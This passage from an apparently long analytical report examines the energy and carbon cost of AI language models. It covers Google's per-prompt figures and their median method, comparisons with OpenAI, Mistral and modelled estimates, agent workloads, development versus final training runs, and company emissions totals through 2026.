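| Overhead | 3 kW × 24 h × 0.09 | 6.5 kWh | 0.02 Wh |
| Idle | 1 kW × 8 h | 8.0 kWh | 0.02 Wh |
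| Active host | 30% of 64 kWh | 19.2 kWh | 0.06 Wh |
| Active accelerators | 70% of 64 kWh | 44.8 kWh | 0.14 Wh |
| Total | 3 kW × 24 h × 1.09 | 78.5 kWh | 0.24 Wh |

The machine is hypothetical, but its energy per prompt matches Google's published figures for each part. Energy per prompt depends as much on the number of prompts as on the power. If the same machine answered half as many prompts at the same power, each would take 0.48 Wh.

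Elsworth and colleagues also calculated a narrower figure, 0.10 Wh, to resemble earlier benchmarks. It counts only the energy used by active accelerators in the tenth of data centres that used the least energy per prompt.

| Wh per median prompt | All data centres | Most efficient tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Active host | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02 |
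| Overhead | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| All four | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Counting the three missing parts at the efficient sites would add 0.07 Wh to the narrow figure, and including the other sites would add another 0.07 Wh. In *How much energy does Google's AI use?*, Google executives Vahdat and Dean (2025) call the narrow figure "an optimistic scenario at best".

The comparison can help correct other measurements, many of which cover only GPUs. Dividing 0.24 by 0.14 gives a multiplier of about 1.7, somewhat lower than the factor of two that journalists had used. But the multiplier corrects only for missing equipment. Applying it to the narrow 0.10 Wh gives 0.17 Wh, still well below the full 0.24 Wh, because machines at an average site do less work for the energy they use.

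Google left out users' devices and the networks outside its data centres because it doesn't control them. It left out the networks inside its data centres because they use very little energy for a text prompt. It also left out data storage and model training, and said it would leave training to future work. The idle energy covers machines assigned to Gemini's models, so it presumably excludes accelerators that Google had installed but not yet assigned to any model.

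### How Google calculates the median

Google calculates a daily median from each model's average energy per prompt. It ranks the models from lowest to highest average, then counts the prompts each model handled, in that order, until it reaches half the day's total. The average for the model that handled the halfway prompt becomes the day's median. A true median would require the energy of each individual prompt.

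Suppose an assistant uses three models:

| Model | Share of prompts | Average energy per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 45% | 0.10 Wh |
| Medium | 40% | 0.24 Wh |
| Large | 15% | 3.00 Wh |

The median prompt goes to the medium model and uses 0.24 Wh. The mean is 0.59 Wh, and the large model uses three quarters of all the energy. If the large model used 30 Wh per prompt instead of 3, the median would stay the same, but the mean would rise to 4.6 Wh.

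Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a small number of prompts use a disproportionate amount of energy. These prompts involve a lot of text or go to models whose machines are often idle, and their effect on the mean varies a lot over time. The median is a sensible choice for describing a typical user's prompt, but it is a poor guide to the assistant's total energy use, which includes the heavy prompts.

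AI Singapore's *Is Google’s Reveal of Gemini’s Impact Progress or Greenwashing?* (2025) objects that Google's median doesn't reflect complex reasoning or summaries of long texts, and that Google doesn't say how long the median prompt and its answer are. Mytton, in *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, adds that the paper never precisely defines a prompt. Google could answer most of these criticisms without new measurements, because it already has each model's average energy and number of prompts, which are enough to calculate the mean.

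### A 33-fold fall in one year

Elsworth and colleagues report that the median prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than in May 2024. They attribute a factor of 23 to better models and 1.4 to fuller use of the machines. The better models include small models that Google trains to imitate its larger ones, and models that use only some of their parameters for each prompt.

The fall implies that the median prompt used about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. That is more than twice the best-known outside estimate for ChatGPT, about 3 Wh, which the researcher Alex de Vries published in 2023. Later studies treat his estimate as far too high. The two figures describe different companies' products, but they suggest that his estimate may have been more accurate for its time than it now seems.

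The way Google calculates the median can also exaggerate a change. In the three-model example, moving 6% of prompts from the medium model to the small one would put the halfway prompt on the small model. The median would fall by 58%, from 0.24 to 0.10 Wh, but the mean by only about 1%. Google doesn't report whether the halfway prompt moved to a different model during the year. A 33-fold drop is too large to be only an effect of the method, but the energy of the average prompt may have fallen by much less, or by more.

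Outside evidence on efficiency is mixed. Sustainable AI Group tested more than 20 open models and used the results to estimate the energy use of closed models, which developers don't release for others to run. The group published its estimates in September 2026. It found no meaningful relationship between a model's release date and its energy use, but developers' most capable models used nearly four times as much energy on average as their lightweight ones. A company could therefore cut its energy per prompt substantially by sending more prompts to smaller models, even if its largest models became no more efficient. The group's estimates for Gemini rely on Google's own figure, so they can't be used to confirm that figure.

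Google does not seem to have published a newer per-prompt figure. Its web page *Innovating across our operations and supply chain* otherwise gives results for 2025, but it still presents the fall between May 2024 and May 2025, and notes that nobody has independently verified the estimates.

### Two carbon figures for the same prompt

Elsworth and colleagues report emissions of 0.03 grams of CO2e per prompt. They multiply the energy per prompt by Google's market-based carbon intensity for 2024 and add 0.010 grams, mostly for making the hardware. The market-based intensity was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour after credit for clean-energy purchases, compared with a location-based intensity of 345 grams.

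| | Market-based | Location-based |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon intensity | 94 g/kWh | 345 g/kWh |
| Electricity for 0.24 Wh | 0.023 g | 0.083 g |
| Hardware and direct emissions | 0.010 g | 0.010 g |
| Total per prompt | 0.033 g | 0.093 g |

The location-based total is nearly three times the published one. Google reports that emissions per prompt fell by a factor of 44 over the year, partly because its market-based carbon intensity fell from 135 to 94 grams. The location-based intensity fell only from 366 to 345 grams, so using it would reduce the overall factor to about 35.

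PC Gamer's *They're just hiding the critical information* reports that the engineering professor Shaolei Ren was among the experts who disputed Google's findings. Ren and de Vries, who now publishes as de Vries-Gao, argued that Google should have included the location-based figure. Google used the market-based method because it credits companies for buying carbon-free energy. But the GHG Protocol asks for both figures in corporate reports, and giving both here would have taken one more line in a table. The paper does give both carbon intensities, so readers can calculate the location-based figure themselves.

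### OpenAI, Mistral and the outside models

Two other companies published figures for their assistants in the summer of 2025. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a June blog post that an average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. He didn't explain how OpenAI had obtained the number or which equipment it covered. Elsworth and colleagues point out that the figure therefore can't be compared with other estimates.

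Mistral AI, a French company, commissioned a life-cycle assessment of its model Mistral Large 2 with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, ADEME. Mistral reported 1.14 grams of CO2e for a 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat. (A token is a word or part of a word.) Llopis-Garcia notes that this figure excludes training, and Mistral doesn't give the energy per answer. The 1.14 grams is about 35 times Google's market-based total and 12 times its location-based one. Without the energy figure, outsiders can't tell how much of the gap comes from the model, the electricity or the manufacture of the hardware.

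Researchers at Microsoft took a different approach. Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues (2025), in *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling*, modelled large open models on Nvidia H100 servers, using published speed tests. Their basic formula is:

energy per query = PUE × server power × output tokens ÷ tokens produced per second

For example, a server that draws 7.1 kW and produces 2,300 tokens a second for all its users combined uses 0.31 Wh to generate 300 tokens at a PUE of 1.2. The researchers drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE. For models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median result was also 0.31 Wh, and half of the results lay between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

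The high speed depends on *batching*, in which a server works on many users' prompts at once. Oviedo and colleagues found that studies without batching and other common optimisations overestimated the energy by a factor of 4 to 20. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one benchmark gave the equivalent of 1.01 Wh, while their own figure was 0.09 Wh.

| Figure | What it describes | Included | Excluded or unknown |
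|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 0.24 Wh | Median text prompt, measured | Accelerators, host, idle machines, overhead | Training, storage, outside networks |
| OpenAI, 0.34 Wh | Average query | Not stated | Not stated |
| Mistral, 1.14 g CO2e | Answer of 400 tokens | Serving, by life-cycle assessment | Training; energy not given |
| Oviedo and colleagues, 0.31 Wh | Median query, modelled | Whole server and overhead | Training; idle machines and networking appear only in their fleet total |

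*TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates, includes five figures for standard chat services that all lie between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. Older and less comparable estimates for a short answer differ by a factor of 100. Some of the agreement among the five could be a coincidence, because Google's figure is a median that includes idle machines, while OpenAI's is an average whose scope is unknown. The size of the models is also uncertain. Llopis-Garcia's own method suggests that the published figures are about right for the largest class of models but several times too high for a medium-sized one.

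### From one prompt to a company's total

Google compared its median prompt to watching television for less than nine seconds. The Decoder called this "classic PR", because the environmental impact comes from billions of prompts a day. A billion prompts a day at 0.24 Wh each would use 88 GWh a year, or about 0.2% of the 42 TWh that Google's data centres used in 2025. Even if machine learning still used only 10% of that electricity, the low end of its share in 2019 to 2021, these prompts would account for about 2% of machine learning's share.

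The multiplication isn't valid, though, because it uses a median. The total is the number of prompts times the mean, which can be very different from the median. Oviedo and colleagues estimate that a billion ordinary queries a day would use 0.73 GWh, or 0.73 Wh per query, more than twice their median of 0.31 Wh. Part of the difference comes from a factor of 1.31 that they apply to the whole fleet for uneven demand during the day, spare servers and networking. Without it, the mean is still about 0.56 Wh, or 1.8 times the median, because a minority of long answers use much of the energy.

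Longer answers raise the mean further. Some models write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, and Oviedo and colleagues estimate a median of 3.91 Wh for queries with about 5,000 output tokens. If one query in ten produced this much output, a billion queries a day would use 1.7 GWh.

| Assumption for a billion queries a day | Energy per query | Energy per year | Compared with Google's data centres in 2025 |
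|---|---|---|---|
| Google's median | 0.24 Wh | 88 GWh | 0.2% |
| Oviedo and colleagues, ordinary queries | 0.73 Wh | 266 GWh | 0.6% |
| Oviedo and colleagues, a tenth of them long | 1.7 Wh | 620 GWh | 1.5% |

The same number of queries could therefore use seven times as much energy as the simple multiplication gives. Oviedo and colleagues, all Microsoft employees, consider the load manageable. They expect better models, software and chips to cut the 1.7 GWh to 0.8 GWh, though they warn that greater efficiency could lead people to ask for more and longer answers.

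Google counted prompts for its study but did not include the count in the paper. OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh per query is easier to scale to a yearly total because it is an average and the number of queries is roughly known. Oviedo and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT queries a day in July 2025, which at that rate would use about 310 GWh a year. This total would still omit whatever OpenAI's figure leaves out.

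A company's total must also include all its other products. Google's measurement covers only text prompts to the Gemini assistant. MIT Technology Review's *In a first, Google has released data on how much energy* emphasises that it excludes image and video generation, which can take much more energy. It also excludes the models that rank search results, choose advertisements and recommend videos, and the models that cloud customers run. Bahi lists AI-generated search answers as a task but gives no energy value for them, although they probably reach more people than any chatbot. Even with all these products added, the total would cover only serving.

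### Reasoning, video and agents

A small number of demanding tasks can use more energy than a great many short answers. Bahi adjusts published estimates so that they all include the server and the building's overhead but exclude idle machines, then takes the median for each task. A billion median Gemini prompts would use 240 MWh, and the last column below shows how many of each task would use the same amount.

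| Task | Energy | Range of estimates | Number that would use 240 MWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image | 1.2 Wh | 0.63 to 13 Wh | 200 million |
| One answer from a reasoning model | 4.7 Wh | 1.1 to 34 Wh | 51 million |
| One short video | 124 Wh | 4.3 to 944 Wh | 1.9 million |
| One task for an AI agent | 150 Wh | 60 to 290 Wh | 1.6 million |
| One developer's day with coding agents | 2,150 Wh | 1,200 to 5,900 Wh | 110,000 |

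An *agent* is a model that works through a task in many steps, such as reading a program's files, changing them and running tests. By these values, serving 110,000 programmers who used agents all day would take as much energy as serving a billion median prompts.

The evidence for the larger values is thin. One modelling study supplied nine of the ten estimates for reasoning. The video estimates come from open models rather than the commercial services most people use, and the agent values come from two people's logs of their own work.

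Agents use so much energy partly because they process a lot of text at every step. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, in which the median request from an agent contained 68,000 tokens of context, compared with a median of about 1,000 or less in ordinary chat. The agent had already processed about 63,000 of those tokens in earlier steps, and the system had stored the results in a *cache*. Reusing them takes less energy than processing the text again, but the model still has to read them from memory for every token it writes.

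Estimates treat this reading very differently. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) analysed ten weeks of one engineer's work with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. The engineer gave it 752 tasks, and cached text made up 94.8% of the nearly one billion tokens in the logs. EcoLogits, a widely used calculator that counts only output tokens, put the energy at about 10 kWh. The paper's own model, which adds the energy used to read the cache, put it at about 250 kWh, roughly equal to a million median Gemini prompts. Both estimates include the server and the building's overhead but not idle capacity or training.

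That is 13 Wh per task by one method and about 330 Wh by the other. The higher estimate seems more plausible, because the lower one leaves out nearly all the tokens and so probably misses real work. But the researchers had tested their model only on requests with about 500 tokens of input, so the higher estimate extrapolates to contexts hundreds of times longer. They also calculate that starting every task with an empty context would have cut their estimate by about 60%, which suggests that users' habits greatly affect energy use.

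*Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) provides at least one direct measurement. It metered a server with two Nvidia GPUs from the recent Blackwell generation while an agent solved a problem from SWE-bench, a test built from real software faults. The whole server used 2,989 kilojoules, or about 830 Wh. With reasoning switched on, problems from two mathematics sets used an average of 87 Wh and 15 Wh each. However, the agent had the server to itself and used 63 times as much energy per output token as the same equipment did when serving many requests at once. A company that batches its agents' work would need less energy per task, but how much less depends on how well it can combine long, irregular jobs.

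Sustainable AI Group's estimates avoid some of this problem by comparing sessions on the same model under realistic serving conditions. A typical agent session used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat session, and a heavy agent session used more than 100 times as much. According to the group's *CLEER Dashboard*, these figures include energy for the host, idle capacity and overhead as well as the accelerators. If the ratios are roughly right, agents would use more energy than chat at any company where agents made up more than about 4% of sessions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could check the ratios by measuring their own machines, but as of October 2026, Bahi had found no published measurement from any provider of a leading commercial agent.

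## 2022 to 2026: the development work behind a final training run

Developers who publish the energy used to make a model usually count only the final training run, but a few research groups have also counted the experiments. Their results are easiest to compare as the ratio of total development energy to the energy of the final run. At a ratio of 3, a project whose final run used 100 MWh used 300 MWh in total.

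### BLOOM: one model and the rest of its project

BLOOM is a language model with 176 billion parameters. More than a thousand researchers built it in BigScience, a year-long public project that ended in May 2022, and trained it on the French supercomputer Jean Zay. In *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023) estimated the emissions of the final training run and the project's other computing.

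The final run used about 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 118 days, or 1.08 million GPU-hours. The researchers couldn't record power use throughout the run, so they multiplied the hours by the chip's rated 400 watts, reasoning that the GPUs were nearly always close to fully busy, and got 433 MWh. France's low-carbon grid emitted 57 grams per kilowatt-hour, so the run's emissions came to 24.7 tonnes.

They measured the machines' power in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kW. Turning the servers on without giving them work added 64 kW, and training added another 109 kW. The power added by training, called dynamic power, was therefore just over half of the 200 kW total.

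Luccioni and colleagues treated the 433 MWh as dynamic energy and added 257 MWh for everything else (idle power, network, storage and cooling), for a total of 690 MWh. This probably counts some energy twice, because a GPU's rated power already includes what it draws when idle. The measured 200 kW, which covers the same equipment, gives only 568 MWh over the run's 2,838 hours.

For the whole project they used the simpler method, GPU-hours times rated power:

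| Work | Energy | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Final run of BLOOM | 433 MWh | 37% |
| Model with 104 billion parameters | 267 MWh | 23% |
| Model with 1 billion parameters | 159 MWh | 14% |
| Models with 13 and 6 billion parameters | 139 MWh | 12% |
| Other models | 64 MWh | 6% |
| Data processing, benchmarking and similar | 58 MWh | 5% |
| Evaluation | 43 MWh | 4% |
| Total | 1,163 MWh | 100% |

The ratio is 2.7. More than 90% of the GPU-hours outside the final run were on V100s, an older and less efficient chip, so the same experiments on A100s would probably have used less energy and given a lower ratio. *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model, compares the result with an estimate for OPT, a Meta model of almost the same size. OPT's developers put their total at roughly twice the final run.

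### The Allen Institute's 813 experiments

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, develops open language models called OLMo. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models* (2025), Morrison, Na and colleagues measured the power used by the experiments as well as the final training runs. During each run, they logged the GPU power of one server several times a second, multiplied it by the number of servers and added data-centre overhead. Their totals are too low because they left out other processors, memory and network equipment.

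Logging power use throughout a run removes the need to assume that GPUs always draw their rated power. In one run, each H100 drew more than 600 watts while training but just over 100 watts whenever the software paused to save a copy of the model.

The team did 813 development runs. Some made training more stable, others compared settings or data mixtures, and others trained small models to predict how larger ones would perform. These runs took 680,000 GPU-hours and used 459 MWh. The final runs used 913 MWh, so development and final runs together used about 1.5 times as much energy as the final runs alone.

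That ratio counts as final runs six models that the institute trained for internal experiments and never released. They used 84 of the 913 MWh, and moving them to development raises the ratio to 1.7. BLOOM's ratio of 2.7 divides the whole project's energy by that of its largest model. The same calculation for the Allen Institute, 1,372 MWh divided by 230 MWh, gives 6.0. The institute's lower published ratio therefore doesn't mean that it experimented less than the BLOOM project did.

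Morrison and colleagues found that development used half as much energy as the final runs, or a third of the total. This result is also easy to misquote. *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025), which leaves out development runs, cites them for the statement that such runs can cause at least half of the total footprint. BLOOM's figure of 63% would have supported that statement.

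### What companies spend on experiments

Neither project came from a large commercial laboratory. Those companies don't publish how much energy their experiments use, but press reports and stock-market filings give some of their spending on computing. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry's use of computing, has used these figures to estimate the share of that spending that goes to final training runs.

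Epoch AI took OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents that OpenAI shared with investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter were projections. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research, but the accounts spread the research cost over "multiple years". Epoch AI guessed that this meant two years, so it estimated that OpenAI actually spent $2 billion on research computing in 2024. Adding training brings research and development (R&D) to $5 billion, compared with roughly $2 billion for serving. If the cost was spread over three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion.

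Final runs cost about $480 million, or 9.6% of the $5 billion. Most of that probably went to GPT-4.5, for which Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days and $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour. Multiplying the low ends gives $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but the range shows how uncertain the estimate is.

Two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D computing costs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared those costs with estimates for the models that each company released. They allowed a delay of one quarter between spending and release, and calculated the cost of a final run like this:

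cost = operations ÷ (chip's peak operations per hour × utilisation) × price per GPU-hour

A run of 10²⁴ operations on Nvidia's H800 takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours at 25% utilisation, and costs about $2.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15 to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, which puts the cost of the same run between $1.2 million and $5.6 million.

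| | Basis | Final runs' share of development | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | Energy at rated power | 37% | 2.7 |
| Allen Institute, released models | Measured GPU energy | 60% | 1.7 |
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion of spending | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to 2025 | $141 million of spending | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million of spending | 12.3% | 8.1 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on its video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, but this is an underestimate because the R&D total still includes work on them. Z.ai's share is probably too high because its disclosed figure covers only rented computing, and the company also owns some machines.

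Denain and Wu considered whether companies that trail the leaders need fewer experiments because they can copy what already works. MiniMax fits that idea and Z.ai doesn't, but estimates for only three companies, with such wide margins of error, aren't enough to tell whether it's right.

The companies' ratios are higher than those of the two research projects partly because they include more kinds of work. A company's R&D total includes basic research, synthetic data, abandoned models and experiments for models it will release in a later year, while BLOOM's total covers one project. Multiplying the published figure for a final run by 2.7 therefore gives a rough estimate for a project like BLOOM, whereas multiplying it by 10 assigns the run a share of all the laboratory's R&D.

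### From dollars to energy

Turning spending into energy takes one more formula:

energy = spending ÷ price per GPU-hour × power per GPU × PUE

At $2 per GPU-hour, 1 kW for each GPU with its share of the server, and a PUE of 1.2, OpenAI's 2024 spending converts as follows:

| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | GPU-hours | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.48 billion | 0.24 billion | 0.3 TWh |
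| Other development | $4.52 billion | 2.26 billion | 2.7 TWh |
| Serving | $1.8 billion | 0.9 billion | 1.1 TWh |
| Total | $6.8 billion | 3.4 billion | 4.1 TWh |

OpenAI's disclosed figures for computing capacity provide a check on the estimate from spending. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the company had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023 and 0.6 at the end of 2024, an average of 0.4 if it grew steadily. Machines drawing three quarters of that all year would use 2.6 TWh, or about 3.2 TWh with overhead. The estimate from spending is nearly a third higher. Assuming a price of $2.60 per GPU-hour would close the gap. That price is plausible because H100 rentals fell from about $3 in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024.

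Price changes can also make spending a misleading way to compare energy use between years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that GPU-hours became about 30% more expensive in 2026, so a company's spending could rise by about 30% with no change in its energy use.

Chip generation also affects how much energy each dollar of computing uses. Epoch AI puts server power per GPU at about 810 watts for the A100, 1,275 for the H100 and 1,830 for the newer GB200. If a laboratory rents A100s at $1 an hour for experiments and H100s at $2 an hour for its final run, each dollar covers 0.81 kWh of experiments but only 0.64 kWh of the final run. Development then accounts for a larger share of energy than of spending.

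Low use of the chips has the opposite effect. A rented GPU costs the same whether it is busy or idle, but it draws less power when idle. If OpenAI's GPUs averaged 1 kW in final runs and 0.8 kW in other development, final runs would account for 12% of the energy, compared with 9.6% of the spending. If other development averaged 0.6 kW, they would account for 15% of the energy.

The Allen Institute's totals suggest that development runs use only modestly less energy per GPU-hour than final runs. Its development runs used about 0.68 kWh per GPU-hour, including overhead, and its final runs used about 0.79. The final-run figure leaves out one model trained on another organisation's supercomputer, because the institute's total probably excludes those hours. Denain and Wu warn that experiments may perform far fewer operations per dollar than final runs, but a GPU that computes inefficiently can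 still draw a lot of power.

The largest mistake would be to convert all of a company's R&D spending into electricity, rather than only the part spent on computing. OpenAI's R&D expenses in 2025 were $19 billion, of which Epoch AI attributes only about $8 billion to computing. The rest paid for things such as staff and data, so converting the full $19 billion would overstate electricity use by a factor of about 2.4.

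### Why OpenAI's split leaned towards development

OpenAI spent nearly three quarters of its 2024 computing budget on development. In Google's measurements for 2019 to 2021 and Meta's figures from about the same time, serving accounted for most of the total. Epoch AI has also compiled spending for Anthropic from press reports and for two Chinese companies from their listing documents.

| | What is divided | Development | Serving |
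|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2019 to 2021 | Energy | 40% | 60% |
| Meta, published 2022 | Power capacity | 30% | 70% |
| OpenAI, 2024 | Spending | 74% | 26% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Spending | about 50% | about 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Spending | 60% | 40% |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | Spending | 79% | 21% |
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | Spending | 95% | 5% |

OpenAI's spending and Google's energy use are split differently between development and serving, and measuring one in dollars and the other in energy can't explain much of the gap. For the two splits to match, a dollar spent on serving would have to buy about four times as much electricity as a dollar spent on development. On similar rented hardware, that would require the development machines to sit idle nearly all the time.

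OpenAI's spending also leaves out the computing Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products, which explains more of the gap between OpenAI and Google. Epoch AI thinks this serving may add around 25% to OpenAI's computing, with 50% as an upper bound. If the same was true in 2024, including it would raise serving's share from 26% to 41%, or at most to 51%, which is still below Google's 60%.

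Google and Meta also have a different mix of products. Their older figures cover search, advertising and recommendation models, which run constantly. Epoch AI cites analysts who estimated in mid-2025 that recommendation systems still used 50 to 60% of Meta's GPUs. These systems probably shift the split towards serving, although Meta also retrains them often. Neither company publishes a separate split for its language models.

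Among language-model companies, however, serving takes between 5% and about 50% of the computing budget, a range that product mix can't explain. The share seems to depend on how much paying use a company has relative to its research. The clearest evidence comes from OpenAI, where serving grew from about a quarter of the computing budget in 2024 to half in 2025, while the main product remained a chatbot. Revenue rose over the same period from about $3.7 billion to $13 billion, the latter figure from *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026).

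BLOOM is at the other extreme. Luccioni and colleagues tracked a public copy of the model on 16 GPUs for 18 days, during which it answered 230,768 requests and used 914 kWh. About three quarters of that energy went to keeping the model in memory. At this rate, serving would take 23 years to use as much energy as the final training run and more than 60 to match the whole project.

### The evidence for 2026

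Anthropic provided the most recent figures when it filed on 26 October 2026 to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of the year. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) gives computing costs of $5.6 billion and revenue of $11.6 billion for the second quarter.

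Anthropic's $8.945 billion computing expense for the first half of 2026 combines development and serving. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent 60 cents on serving for every dollar of revenue. At that rate, serving would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, more than the entire computing expense, so its cost must have fallen relative to revenue. For serving to make up less than half of the expense, it would have had to cost under 27 cents per dollar of revenue, less than half the 2025 rate. Spending on serving has therefore probably reached the level of spending on development, or come close, though a large price rise or a big gain in efficiency could have kept it lower.

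OpenAI has also filed for an IPO, but confidentially, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO as it positions itself for AI arms race*. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. That figure is a total with no breakdown.

Epoch AI cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that training at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, takes roughly 40% of all Google's computing capacity. This is close to Google's own measurement for 2019 to 2021, when training used two fifths of its machine-learning energy. The match may be a coincidence, because the newer figure measures capacity rather than energy and excludes training by other teams and by cloud customers. Still, the estimate suggests that development remains a large part of the work at a company with billions of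 users.

### Should a released model carry the failed runs?

Morrison and colleagues want developers to disclose the energy used by failed runs, searches for good settings and tests of new designs. A natural next step is to add that energy to the figure for the released model. BLOOM's developers used the smaller models to choose its design, and without them the final run might have failed or produced a worse model. If only the final run counts, a laboratory can also use a lot of energy searching for an efficient design and still report a low figure for the model.

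It is hard to decide which experiments' energy to count toward which model. For example, a company might use 1,000 MWh on shared experiments and then release three models whose final runs use 100, 200 and 300 MWh.

| | Final run only | Experiments divided equally | Experiments divided by size of final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 100 MWh | 433 MWh | 267 MWh |
| Medium model | 200 MWh | 533 MWh | 533 MWh |
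| Large model | 300 MWh | 633 MWh | 800 MWh |
| Total | 600 MWh | 1,600 MWh | 1,600 MWh |

Both ways of dividing the experiments give the right total, but the small model's footprint differs by more than half between them. No measurement can show which is correct, because the experiments served all three models. Some of BLOOM's smaller models raise the same problem, because they were experiments for the large model that the project also released for others to use.

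Other work doesn't lead directly to a released model. A company may abandon a project after months, or learn something in one year that helps a model two years later. Assigning the energy to a future release would move it out of the year in which the company used it. Companies also benefit from each other's results. If MiniMax avoided experiments by learning from its competitors, its models would have small footprints partly because other companies had run the failed experiments, much as the users of Google's Evolved Transformer benefited from a search they hadn't run.

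A company total avoids all of these problems because it counts each run once, in the year it happened. But a single total doesn't show how much of a laboratory's energy use and emissions came from development, and buyers can't use it to compare two models.

It is probably best to report a figure for each model and a total for the company, and to keep the two separate. Crashes and restarts of the final run clearly belong to the released model, as do experiments that a team ran only for that model. The paper can list these on a separate line, as Luccioni and colleagues did, so that readers can still compare final runs. Shared research and abandoned projects belong in the company total, under a heading for development. Anyone adding up the figures for a company's models would then have to leave out the lines already in that total to avoid counting the same experiments twice.

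## Company totals from 2022 to 2026, and two ways to count their carbon

Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon report their emissions every year. The reports cover all the machine-learning work on the machines the companies operate, along with email, video and office lighting. In the years shown below, Google, Microsoft and Meta together used about 99 TWh of electricity, three times the 33 TWh they used in 2020.

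### Four companies and no line for machine learning

| | Year | Electricity | Compared with 2020 | Scope 2, location-based | Scope 2, market-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2025 | 43.6 TWh | 2.8 times | 15.1 million t | 2.8 million t |
| Microsoft | Year to June 2025 | 37.0 TWh | 3.4 times | 12.0 million t | 2.7 million t |
| Meta | 2024 | 18.4 TWh | 2.6 times | 6.0 million t | 1,358 t |
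| Amazon | 2025 | Not in its carbon table | | Not in its carbon table | 3.7 million t |

Google's figures cover its parent company, Alphabet, and come from the schedules in Ernst & Young's *Independent Accountants’ Review Report* for 2025. The 2020 figure is the 15.4 TWh that Patterson and colleagues used. Microsoft's *Environmental Data Fact Sheet 2026* (2026) covers a financial year that ended six months before Google's. The table uses Meta's figures for 2024, from its *2025 Environmental Data Index* (2025) and *2025 Independent Accountants Review Report* (2025), although Meta launched a new sustainability report in November 2026. According to the index, Meta used 7.17 TWh of electricity in 2020, of which its data centres used 6.97 TWh. In *Sustainable AI*, Wu and colleagues attributed all 7.17 TWh to the data centres.

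Amazon is the hardest company to compare because much of its carbon footprint comes from deliveries, warehouses and the goods it buys. It reports that its footprint grew by 16% in 2025 to 80.9 million tonnes. Purchased electricity made up only 5% of that total, but emissions from it rose by 34% in a year, which Amazon attributes to data centres, electric vehicles and the electrification of buildings. Those emissions are still below the 5.3 million tonnes of 2020, but the two figures may not be comparable because Amazon has recalculated only the years since 2022 with its current method.

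The market-based figure is a poor measure of how much electricity Amazon's machines use. The company added more than 1.2 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the last quarter of 2025. If the new capacity ran at three quarters of its limit all year, it would use about 8 TWh, more than Meta used in 2020.

None of the four companies reports machine learning's energy or carbon separately. Google reports electricity for data centres and other buildings, Microsoft by region and site, and Meta by facility. Amazon doesn't publish separate emissions even for its cloud business, according to Trellis' *Amazon stays stubborn on net zero pledge*. Figures for individual sites don't provide the missing totals either. Data centres that Microsoft owns used only about 43% of its electricity, according to S&P Global (2026), and the company is leasing more capacity from others.

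### Google's accounts for 2025

Google used 44.0 TWh of energy in 2025. Electricity accounted for 43.6 TWh, and the rest was mostly fuel and purchased heat. Data centres used 42.4 TWh, or 97% of the electricity.

Sources give different growth rates for Google's electricity use. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026) gives 39% for the whole company. Brandt gives 37% for "electricity demand", which most likely refers to data centres. Axios compares that figure directly with the previous year's 27%, which was for data centres according to Brandt's earlier post, *Read Google’s 10th annual Environmental Report* (2025).

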